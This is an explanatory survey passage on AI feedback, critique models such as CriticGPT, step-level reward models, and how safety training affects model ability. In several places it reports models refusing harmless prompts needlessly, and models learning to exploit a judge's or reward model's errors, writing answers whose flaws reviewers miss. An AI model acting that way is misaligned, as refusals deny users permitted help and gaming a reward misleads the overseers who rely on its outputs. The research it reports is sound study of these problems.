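The most serious doubt about AI feedback is that the judge brings abilities from its own training. PaLM 2 L is much larger than the model it was helping to train, so some of the improvement may be distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation. If distillation explains the gain, the stronger model could write good answers for the weaker one to imitate, without comparisons or reinforcement learning.

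Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this alternative in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many open models of the time had first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on judgements from the stronger GPT-4, so the apparent benefit of the second step could have come from switching to a stronger model. The researchers trained several open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, in different ways on the same prompts. They scored each model by how often a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

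In the usual arrangement, models imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and received GPT-4's feedback on the rest. They did better than models that imitated GPT-3.5 on all the prompts, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. But models that only imitated GPT-4's answers did as well or better, whatever the base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

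These results are more striking because the test should have favoured AI feedback. The judge that supplied the training labels also did the final scoring, using the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the student's own answers include too few excellent ones for feedback to reinforce. They illustrate this with an artificial problem that has 100 possible answers, where the teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile for quality and the student's on the 40th. Even when the labels come from the true quality scores, a student trained with feedback on its own answers does worse than a model that copies the teacher.

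People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but the same may not be true of a model. A model has to process both answers before choosing one, so, as Sharma and colleagues point out, comparing them may take more compute than writing a new one.

The researchers don't think their finding undermines human feedback, since people asked to write thousands of answers may write mediocre ones and still recognise better ones when they see them. They also expect AI feedback to do better than imitation when the student model sometimes produces excellent answers and the judge can identify them. AI judges scored the answers, so the results reflect the preferences of GPT-4 and Claude rather than those of people.

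Distillation from a stronger model can't explain every result, because some judges are no stronger than the model they train. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the judge. Its choices matched people's on only 63% of pairs, yet the model trained with it beat the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained with the large judge. After adjustment for length, both win rates were 59%. In another experiment, they skipped the reward model and had the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. For the task of writing helpful replies, the judge was an exact copy of the model at the start of training, and people still preferred the trained model's replies to the original's 66% of the time.

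*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) argues that the most capable models don't necessarily give much better feedback than weaker ones. It proposes training a weak model on some labelled comparisons and using it to label many more.

I would put the dividing line at who the judge is.

The distillation objection is strong for small open models that learned from GPT-4. It is much weaker for a developer whose model judges its own answers, because that developer has no better model to imitate. Self-judgement can still pass on earlier human work. In the version of Constitutional AI where the judge wrote out its reasoning, it had already been trained with RLHF on human labels for helpfulness.

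### From harm to writing style and research reports

All these experiments measured only preferences or harmfulness, so they don't show whether AI feedback improves a model's maths, code or factual knowledge. Developers of large models have since adopted AI feedback for a much wider range of tasks than Anthropic's first experiment covered.

Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another edition of his RLHF Book, describes how the uses of AI feedback expanded. It began as a replacement for human preference labels. Developers later used the same kind of AI judge to evaluate models, and then to provide rewards by assessing answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks such as writing a research report, where no program can check whether the answer is right.

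The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, credits "the constitutional AI approach" with significantly improving the model's performance in subjective evaluations. DeepSeek used the approach for general tasks whose answers are hard to check, with votes by DeepSeek-V3 itself as the feedback. The report gives no figure for the improvement and describes no version of the model trained without self-judgement, so this is the developers' claim rather than the result of an ablation.

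Comparing V3 before and after post-training wouldn't show how much self-judgement added, because V3 also trained on 1.5 million instruction examples, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models. Specialised models derived from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning series wrote the reasoning examples, and an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the others. Part of any overall gain could therefore come from distillation, in which V3 learned to imitate these models.

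Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with verifiable rewards in maths, coding and logic. The technical blog post *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that for subjective tasks, such as creative writing, the model compares pairs of its own answers against rubrics. A tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean lists some of the criteria, including clarity, conversational fluency and not opening with praise for the user. These mostly concern product quality, whereas Anthropic's original principles were about harm.

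In its announcement of K2, Kimi presents self-judgement as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't check. A model judge also helps build K2's training data by assessing simulated tasks against rubrics and keeping the good examples. Because AI feedback enters K2's training in at least two places, an ablation would have to remove both to measure its whole contribution. The announcement doesn't quantify that contribution.

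*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and reports dispensing with conventional reward models that output a single score. For tasks that are hard to verify, the researchers use rubric-guided data and have the model itself evaluate the answers. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge and to answer at the same time. The paper credits this arrangement with "highly robust scoring", but it supports the claim by describing the design, without a controlled comparison. An ablation would also be harder to interpret than in Lee and colleagues' study, because removing the self-judge would remove both the feedback and the model's training in judgement, and that training might itself improve its answers.

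Researchers are still working on making the judges more reliable. *Reward Engine*, from October 2026, notes that judges remain sensitive to the position and presentation of answers, the same weakness Lee and colleagues found in PaLM 2. Its method tests a reward against counterexamples before using it, checks that each repair hasn't broken cases that worked before, and then freezes the result. The paper also measures how well the frozen reward selects among candidate answers, which is direct evidence about a judge's usefulness, though picking the best of several answers is a different task from training a model to write better ones.

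## What did critique models and step-level feedback add?

RLHF and AI feedback both go wrong when the judge can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. A labeller who overlooks a bug will reward the code that contains it, and a model trained on many such choices may learn to write answers whose flaws people tend to miss. Researchers at OpenAI worked on critique models and step-level feedback as remedies, in both cases partly for safety. In step-level feedback, the labeller marks each step of a solution instead of only the result.

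### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues wanted a way to supervise models on work that people struggle to check, such as complex code. They began with an easier task, summarising one aspect of a story or article. Labellers wrote summaries and criticisms of summaries, and the models learned to imitate both.

The team then asked labellers to find flaws in new summaries, either unaided or with up to eight model-written critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had planted and tried to make hard to spot. In one, soldiers take away a girl's mother, when in the story they take her father.

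Labellers found 45% of the planted flaws with the critiques and 27% without them (both ±5 points). The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed, at 71% with the critiques and 73% without. But labellers wrote more criticisms with help, so these figures imply that they also wrote more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23.

The critiques also changed the ratings. Labellers working alone found faults in 54% of the model-written summaries and rated the summaries 5.6 out of 7 on average. With critiques, they found faults in 78% and the average rating was 4.9. Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, and there is no answer key to check them against. The experiment also differs from RLHF, in which labellers choose between answers rather than list their faults. Saunders and colleagues first tried using comparisons but found them harder to work with.

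The researchers also had the model revise its own summaries. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model first picked the best of several critiques. With similar compute, writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best one looked at least as good. Anthropic's finding that large models could skip the critique step in Constitutional AI also suggests that revision may not need critiques.

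### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had found it.

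For one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name starts the same way would also pass the check.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors did, and contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know the relevant software libraries.

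The inserted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data, so natural bugs are a better test. The team took these from mistakes that earlier labellers had caught in ChatGPT's code.

| Author of the critique | Preferred to a critique by a person alone | Serious problems covered | Invented problems and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | 63% | More | Most |
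| Person with CriticGPT | 60% | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT mainly helped by removing false claims. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT, but the researchers still call the rate "quite high". This test can't measure how well critics find natural bugs that people miss, because a person had already found every bug in it.

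A longer critique catches more real bugs and also makes more false claims. To control this trade-off, the team generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

score = reward model's score + λ · number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques. Nobody knows which value is best for training a model. Finding out would require collecting a separate set of RLHF data for each value, which the researchers considered too expensive.

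"LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs" also compared models of different sizes and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT. This is a large compute-equivalent gain, but it applies only to the kind of bug CriticGPT had trained on. On natural bugs, the version of CriticGPT used for the estimate could be less thorough than ChatGPT, which had received more training overall. But it caught more natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

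### From better critiques to a better product

Critique models can improve a product through RLHF only if their critiques lead to better labels, the better labels produce a better reward model, and the better reward model produces a better assistant. The experiments with planted and natural bugs measure only the quality of the critiques.

Some evidence suggests that critique models can help people find errors in training labels. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second labeller rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the figure was 6%. The comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's contribution, because the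 24% seems to cover only answers it had faulted. Reviewers may also have accepted some false criticisms.

In a more direct test, critiques didn't significantly help people pick the correct code. The team collected pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems, one of which had passed the official tests while the other had failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. The task is close to what a labeller does in RLHF and has an objective answer, so the result should count for a lot. But the problems were unusually hard, and the critic was an early version that wrote only one critique per solution.

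McAleese and colleagues didn't measure how critic-assisted labels affect the reward model or the assistant. They say the ideal experiment would compare a model trained on these labels with one trained on labels made without the critic, but it was too expensive. They therefore assume that catching more bugs leads to a better model. They acknowledge that this may not hold, because a critic may introduce consistent biases of its own into the labels, and RLHF could amplify them.

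OpenAI announced CriticGPT in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) and said it had begun work on bringing similar models into its RLHF labelling. Eighteen months later, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) said that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". That remark was about code review, so OpenAI may still have used critics for labelling. Neither publication compares a model trained with CriticGPT's help to one trained without it.

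The later article describes a successor that did become a product. OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of its GPT-5-Codex models and let it read the whole codebase and run code. By October 2025, it was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This is good evidence that programmers find the reviewer useful, though it doesn't show how many of the bugs they would have caught without it.

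Trębacz and colleagues argue that a reviewer for people needs different habits from a checker used in training. They want each comment to be worth more than the trouble it causes:

value = P(correct) · cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) · cost of a false alarm

As an invented example, suppose a programmer loses 60 minutes to each bug the reviewer misses, spends five minutes checking each comment, and wastes another ten on each false alarm. If half the comments are right, each saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. If only a tenth are right, each wastes an average of 8 minutes. During training, false alarms matter less than missed errors, so OpenAI uses separate automated checks for its code-writing models. We therefore can't tell from the reviewer's popularity how much critics improved the model that writes the code.

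### Reward models that write critiques

*Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey of reward models, describes a newer kind of reward model that writes a critique before or along with its verdict. No labeller has to read the critique. Researchers hope that writing out the reasons makes the verdict more accurate, much as writing out a calculation helps a model solve a maths problem.

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tests a related idea, in which one model writes critiques and another reads them while learning to choose between answers. The table gives the accuracy of a small LLaMA-7B reward model on three parts of RewardBench, a standard test.

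| Source of the critiques | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 60% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 49% | 39% | 43% |
| Command R+ | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70% | 63% | 75% |

Good critiques helped a lot with reasoning and only a little with safety. Critiques from the weakest model made the reward model worse on all three parts. On a fourth part, ordinary chat, its critiques raised accuracy from 20% to 57%, while GPT-4 Turbo's raised it only to 25%. The 20% baseline is well below the 50% that guessing would give, so the small reward model must have had some systematic fault there, which is a reason for some caution about its other scores.

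GPT-4 Turbo is also far more capable than LLaMA-7B, so the gains could be due to distillation. The gains were less consistent for a larger, 35-billion-parameter reward model. Critiques from Mixtral, an open model, raised the small reward model's reasoning accuracy from 55% to 67% but left the larger model's at 72%. Critiques from Command R raised the larger model's accuracy to 79%.

DeepSeek's generalist reward model, described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), writes principles suited to the question, critiques the answers using those principles, and then scores them. It can repeat the process several times and combine the scores by voting. The researchers built the model on Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, and found that repeated judging improved its performance more than using a larger model, even one with 671 billion parameters. Critiques make this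 possible because each new critique can cover different points. Repeated judging requires extra computing for every judgement, and RLHF needs a great many.

A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains reward models with human-written critiques, checks for this by comparing a model's critique with what people said about the same pair of answers. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback into a checklist of three to seven points and matches each point to at most one of the model's claims:

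F1 = 2 · matches / (claims by the model + points on the human checklist)

If a model makes five claims and three of them fully match points on a four-point checklist, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. The measure penalises both missed points and padding. It also penalises valid criticisms that the human reviewers overlooked, which is awkward because critics are supposed to find what people miss.

All these results concern the judge. A more accurate judge should train a better model, but how much better depends on whether the model learns to exploit the judge's remaining errors.

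### Feedback on each step

Maths offers a cleaner test of detailed feedback, since a program can check the final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model. The outcome model learned from whether a solution's final answer was right, while the process model learned from people's marks on each step. The paper's main aim was more reliable reasoning, but it also argued that step-level feedback is safer, because it rewards reasoning that people approve of instead of any reasoning that reaches the right answer.

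Labellers supplied about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The team mostly gave them solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer, because these revealed the most about the process model's mistakes. The process model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies them:

score = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Multiplying ten step scores of 0.95 gives a solution score of 0.60. If one step scores 0.10 instead, the solution's score falls to 0.06.

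To test the reward models, the researchers had GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and submitted the one each model scored highest. Choosing by the process model's scores, they solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Choosing by the outcome model's scores worked only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The process model's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

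They also used recent exams, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in pretraining, with 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

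The process model beat the outcome model by 9.1 points overall. But the outcome model was a weak baseline on the three AP exams, where simple voting beat it. The process model beat voting by 4 to 9 points on those exams and by about 20 on the AMC contests.

The two reward models had different training data, so the team ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used the large process model in place of human labellers to mark the same solutions either step by step or as a whole. Step-level feedback worked better at every amount of data. Whole-solution marks from the large model also worked better than checking the final answer, which rewards solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning. So some of step-level feedback's advantage over answer checking came from more accurate labels, and the rest came from showing where the mistake was.

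An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two methods on school-level maths. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study using less step-level feedback. In their own data, a little step-level feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback.

### What kind of negative tax?

Lightman and colleagues conclude that step-level feedback has a negative alignment tax. On the exams, the outcome model scored 63.8 and the process model 72.9, which makes the tax −9.1 points. This compares a safer method with a less safe one, whereas the usual tax compares a model before and after alignment training. The same model wrote the solutions in both cases, and the researchers deliberately didn't train it against either reward model, so the whole gain came from choosing better among its attempts. A user would get that benefit only by generating 100 or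 more solutions to each question.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that on one maths benchmark, training a checker on step-level feedback instead of outcomes improves results as much as an eightfold increase in training compute would. They put the additional training cost at about 0.001% of the original, but this leaves out human labour, the main expense of marking steps by hand. They worked from other researchers' published results and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The eightfold gain comes on top of the gain from using a checker at all, which they put at more than 26-fold, with about 200 times the usual computation per question.

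Using step scores to train the model that writes the solutions has proved harder. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on these scores can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes without reasoning any better. Step-level reward models may also generalise poorly to harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing step-level reward models usually failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step.

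Newer methods aim to provide step-level feedback without human labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programmed checks on each step. A model can't exploit these checks in the same way, but they work only where someone can write the rule in code. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a checker only for predicting whether the whole solution is right. To predict this well, the checker has to find the faulty steps, so it gets better at judging steps without step labels.

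## What do red-teaming and safety data do to general ability?

An alignment tax seems especially likely with red-teaming data and other safety data, because they often teach a model to refuse, whereas critiques and step-by-step marks help it give better answers. Measured losses range from nothing detectable to two-thirds of a model's average score on reasoning tests. They depend on what else the model trains on, how the refusals are written and how large the model is.

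### Llama 2's flat line

More than 350 people red-teamed Meta's Llama 2 chat models, and Meta trained later versions on data from the exercises. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that, over several rounds, the number of prompts per tester per hour that triggered an unacceptable answer from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

Meta also tested whether adding safety data makes a model less helpful. It trained six versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so examples of helpfulness data, and added 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The average safety score rose markedly as the share of safety data grew, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. Meta suggests that helpfulness did not fall because the model already had plenty of helpfulness data.

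Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, which could easily miss a small loss in algebra or factual recall. The flat line is therefore better evidence of how much users would like the answers than of the model's ability.

The downside was that needless refusals became more common as Meta added safety data. Even with all the safety data included, the model needlessly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The model also had trouble with harmless prompts that contained words like "bomb".

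Meta made some of its safety data by putting an instruction to be safe before a prompt, recording the answer, and training the model to give that answer without the instruction. When Meta did this with ordinary prompts, answers got worse and needless refusals increased. Even on harmful prompts, the instruction could make a good answer vague. Meta therefore used the method only on harmful prompts, and kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original answer.

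*Tulu 3* (2024) includes a smaller test on benchmarks. While choosing preference data for DPO, the team tried adding CoCoNot, a dataset that teaches models when not to comply. The mix with CoCoNot averaged 61.17 on the development tests. Two other mixes, each lacking CoCoNot and one other dataset, averaged 61.76 and 61.83. The difference is small and may not be due to CoCoNot, since two datasets changed each time. The team left CoCoNot out of its final preference data.

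### A large tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that training on safety data could seriously damage these models. Their main test used s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained on worked solutions. That earlier training had improved the model's reasoning but also made it far more likely to answer harmful questions.

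Huang and colleagues tried to restore the model's safety by supervised training on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They compared two sets of refusals. They made the first, DirectRefusal, themselves, and its reasoning is always the single line "I should not answer this question!" The second came from SafeChain, an existing dataset in which the model reasons for several paragraphs about why it should decline.

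| Model | AIME 2024 (contest maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With long refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals lowered scores by 30.9 points, and training on long ones lowered them by 7.1. The model trained on short refusals did worse than Qwen did before any reasoning training, even though the safety training took only ten minutes on eight chips. A thousand examples of one-line reasoning may have taught it to think less about everything, but the paper doesn't test this.

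Training on long refusals caused a smaller drop in general ability but left the model much less safe. Part of that measured drop is also uncertain, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point fall there is a difference of three problems.

Short refusals also lowered the other two reasoning models' accuracy on GPQA, by about 15 points each. Long refusals lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek's model by only one point, possibly because a larger DeepSeek model had written them, so they resembled the smaller model's own reasoning. Long refusals lowered the accuracy of the third model, LIMO, by 8 points and did not reduce its share of harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

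### Why the results differ

Meta mixed its safety data with nine times as much helpfulness data. Huang and colleagues trained on refusals alone, after the reasoning training had finished, so nothing in the last stage rewarded the model for reasoning well. They note that DeepSeek's final stage for R1 trained for helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining the model's reasoning. The 30.9-point loss they found is therefore a poor estimate of how much reasoning ability a model would lose to safety training in a full post-training process. The two studies also measured different things, and a model can get worse at contest maths without its everyday answers becoming less popular.

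Mixing general data into safety training helps preserve general ability but weakens the model's refusal of harmful requests. Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 safety examples, first with SFT and then with DPO. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 67 to 43. When they mixed in 10,000 general examples, it fell only to 59. But the model's score on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests, was 76, compared with nearly 100 without the general examples.

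Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, propose that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model, rewrite the reasoning and answers in three safety datasets in its own words, then compared training on the original and rewritten versions. The reasoning figures are averages over GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

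| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Harmless prompts refused, original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 0% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 50% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 51% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 19% |

Rewriting the data recovered much of the loss for two of the datasets, and the models still gave safe answers to at least 96% of harmful prompts on average. Rewriting recovered little of the loss for STAR-1. Even with rewritten data, every model in the table lost at least 9 points.

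R1-ACT also complicates the contrast between short and long refusals. Its original examples hurt the model's reasoning almost as much as DirectRefusal did, even though they include explicit reasoning about whether a request is harmful. They caused far fewer needless refusals, probably because R1-ACT also contains harmless requests that the model is shown recognizing as harmless. When Xie and colleagues used only ten of its examples, all with harmful requests, the model refused 56% of the harmless prompts. So needless refusals and lost reasoning are separate problems, and a dataset can cause one without causing much of the other.

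Accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the team increased the number of short refusals in the training data from 100 to 600. When they kept the total at 600 but replaced original examples with rewritten ones, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The 16.4% and the 29.0% both seem to describe a model trained on 600 original examples, so scores may vary considerably between runs. Much of this data may have been unnecessary, since ten examples from any of the three datasets raised the average rate of safe answers from 38% to at least 88%.

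Xie and colleagues also report that models lost more ability the further their answers drifted from the original model's. This is weaker evidence for their explanation than the rewriting experiment, because they measured the drift on maths problems, and a model that has become bad at maths will write different answers whatever the cause.

Larger models seem to lose less ability. Training on short refusals lowered the average score across GPQA, MATH500 and GSM8K by 47 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 26 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's figure is uncertain, though. Huang's team and Xie's team trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same short refusals, but it scored 48.8% on MATH500 in one study and 74.4% in the other.

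### The tax as an angle

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026), the size of the tax comes from geometry. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. Suppose that shifting these points in one direction makes the model safer, and shifting them in another makes it better at algebra. Let v and c be arrows of length 1 in those two directions, and let δ be the shift that training produces. Then

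safety gain = v · δ

change in ability = c · δ

The penalty for straying from the starting model limits the length of the shift to some budget B. If α is the angle between the two arrows, the largest possible safety gain S for a given change in ability C is

S = C · cos α + sin α · √(B² − C²)

If ability has to stay where it is, C is 0 and the largest safety gain is B · sin α. Young defines the tax rate as the square of the overlap between the arrows, which for a single ability is cos² α. With B = 1, the equation gives these results:

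| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with ability held fixed | Change in ability if training pursues only safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.50 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.50 |

When the angle between safety and ability is 90°, safety training doesn't reduce ability. At 120° it does, which is the ordinary alignment tax. At 60°, training for safety alone also improves algebra, so the tax is negative. The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120° because squaring the cosine removes its sign. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and ability are linked, but not whether safety training helps or hurts ability.

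By the equation in Young's paper, S equals C at 0°, so safety and ability rise together. The hard case, in which any gain in safety means losing almost as much ability, is an angle near 180°. Young's discussion seems mistaken in placing it near 0°.

The theory also separates two sources of overlap. Some overlap may be unavoidable because two abilities draw on the same skills. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may, like manipulation, involve modelling what the reader believes. Other overlap arises only because a model has to pack many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. For m unrelated abilities in d dimensions, this adds about m/d to the tax rate, so 100 such abilities would add 0.10 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000.

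This would help explain why larger models tend to lose less, provided that the number of abilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. As a test, Young proposes plotting the tax on each task against model size. If the tax keeps falling, the overlap was accidental, but if it levels off, safety and that ability really conflict.

Nobody has yet confirmed these predictions, and the paper contains no experiments. It assumes that safety and ability correspond to straight directions and that training changes the model only slightly. A reasoning model that loses half its score has probably changed too much for the second assumption to hold. Young points out that earlier findings fit the theory but would also fit many other theories.

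### Removing the overlap during training

Sun and colleagues use a similar idea to change how a model trains. Each training step follows a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights alters the loss fastest. Their method also computes gradients on small sets of general examples, about 200 each for helpfulness and truthfulness, and subtracts from the safety gradient g whatever part lies along them:

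g_new = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are the directions that matter for general ability. In a toy model with two weights, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the ability direction is (1, 0), the method removes the part of the gradient along the ability direction and keeps (0, 4). It recomputes the ability directions every few steps because they change as the model learns.

The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with SFT followed by DPO. The "before" scores are for the instruction-tuned versions.

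| Test | Llama before | After safety training | With projection | Qwen before | After safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| GPQA | 22.9 | 26.9 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Average of six general tests | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
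| Average of four safety tests | 62.7 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 55.8 | 88.4 | 87.8 |

The paper's headline figure is an "average gain" that combines safety and ability, and it rises from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama and from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen. When the two are averaged separately, projection reduced the average loss in ability from 6.3 to 1.4 points for Llama and from 5.1 to 1.9 for Qwen, with almost no change in safety. Most of the improvement was in following instructions and in AdvGLUE, which tests understanding of deliberately altered text. Qwen's MMLU score fell further with projection than without it.

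The method mainly protects the abilities that its users think to include in the reference examples. After DPO with only helpfulness examples as the reference, Qwen scored 1.9 on SimpleQA, compared with 3.2 with only truthfulness examples. The method also makes training slower. SFT took just under three hours instead of one hour and 49 minutes.

The method can reduce the tax on the general abilities it protects, but because it removes all overlap, it also removes any part of the safety update that would have improved them. In Young's terms, it treats angles of 60° and 120° alike.

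### Safety text in pretraining

The experiments so far add safety data after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues instead put it in the pretraining text. They generated millions of documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These made up about 1% of the training text for a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

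The team then gave base models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the extra documents. On scenarios that the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Guessing would give 50%, and these simple choices show how a model answers a written question more than how it would act.

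The researchers gave all the models the same post-training and tested their general ability.

| When the model saw the extra documents | Average of seven tests | MMLU | ARC Easy (school science) | PIQA (physical common sense) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Throughout | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Last tenth or so of training | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
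| A short extra stage at the end | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Tice and colleagues call this a "minimal safety tax". Average scores fell by only two to four points, but scores on some benchmarks fell further. Models trained on the documents throughout lost 11 points on both ARC Easy and PIQA, and the two trained on them late lost 6 points on MMLU.

It isn't clear how much of the drop in scores the documents caused. Each model took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so the team couldn't repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance. Training on the documents throughout also changed the order of the other data. The ordinary training text came from a collection already tuned for several of these tests, so adding almost anything to it might lower the scores. The study didn't combine the documents with verifiable rewards or with deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training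 a model to reason about written safety rules, so the effect on scores in a current product could be different.

### Can safety data raise ability?

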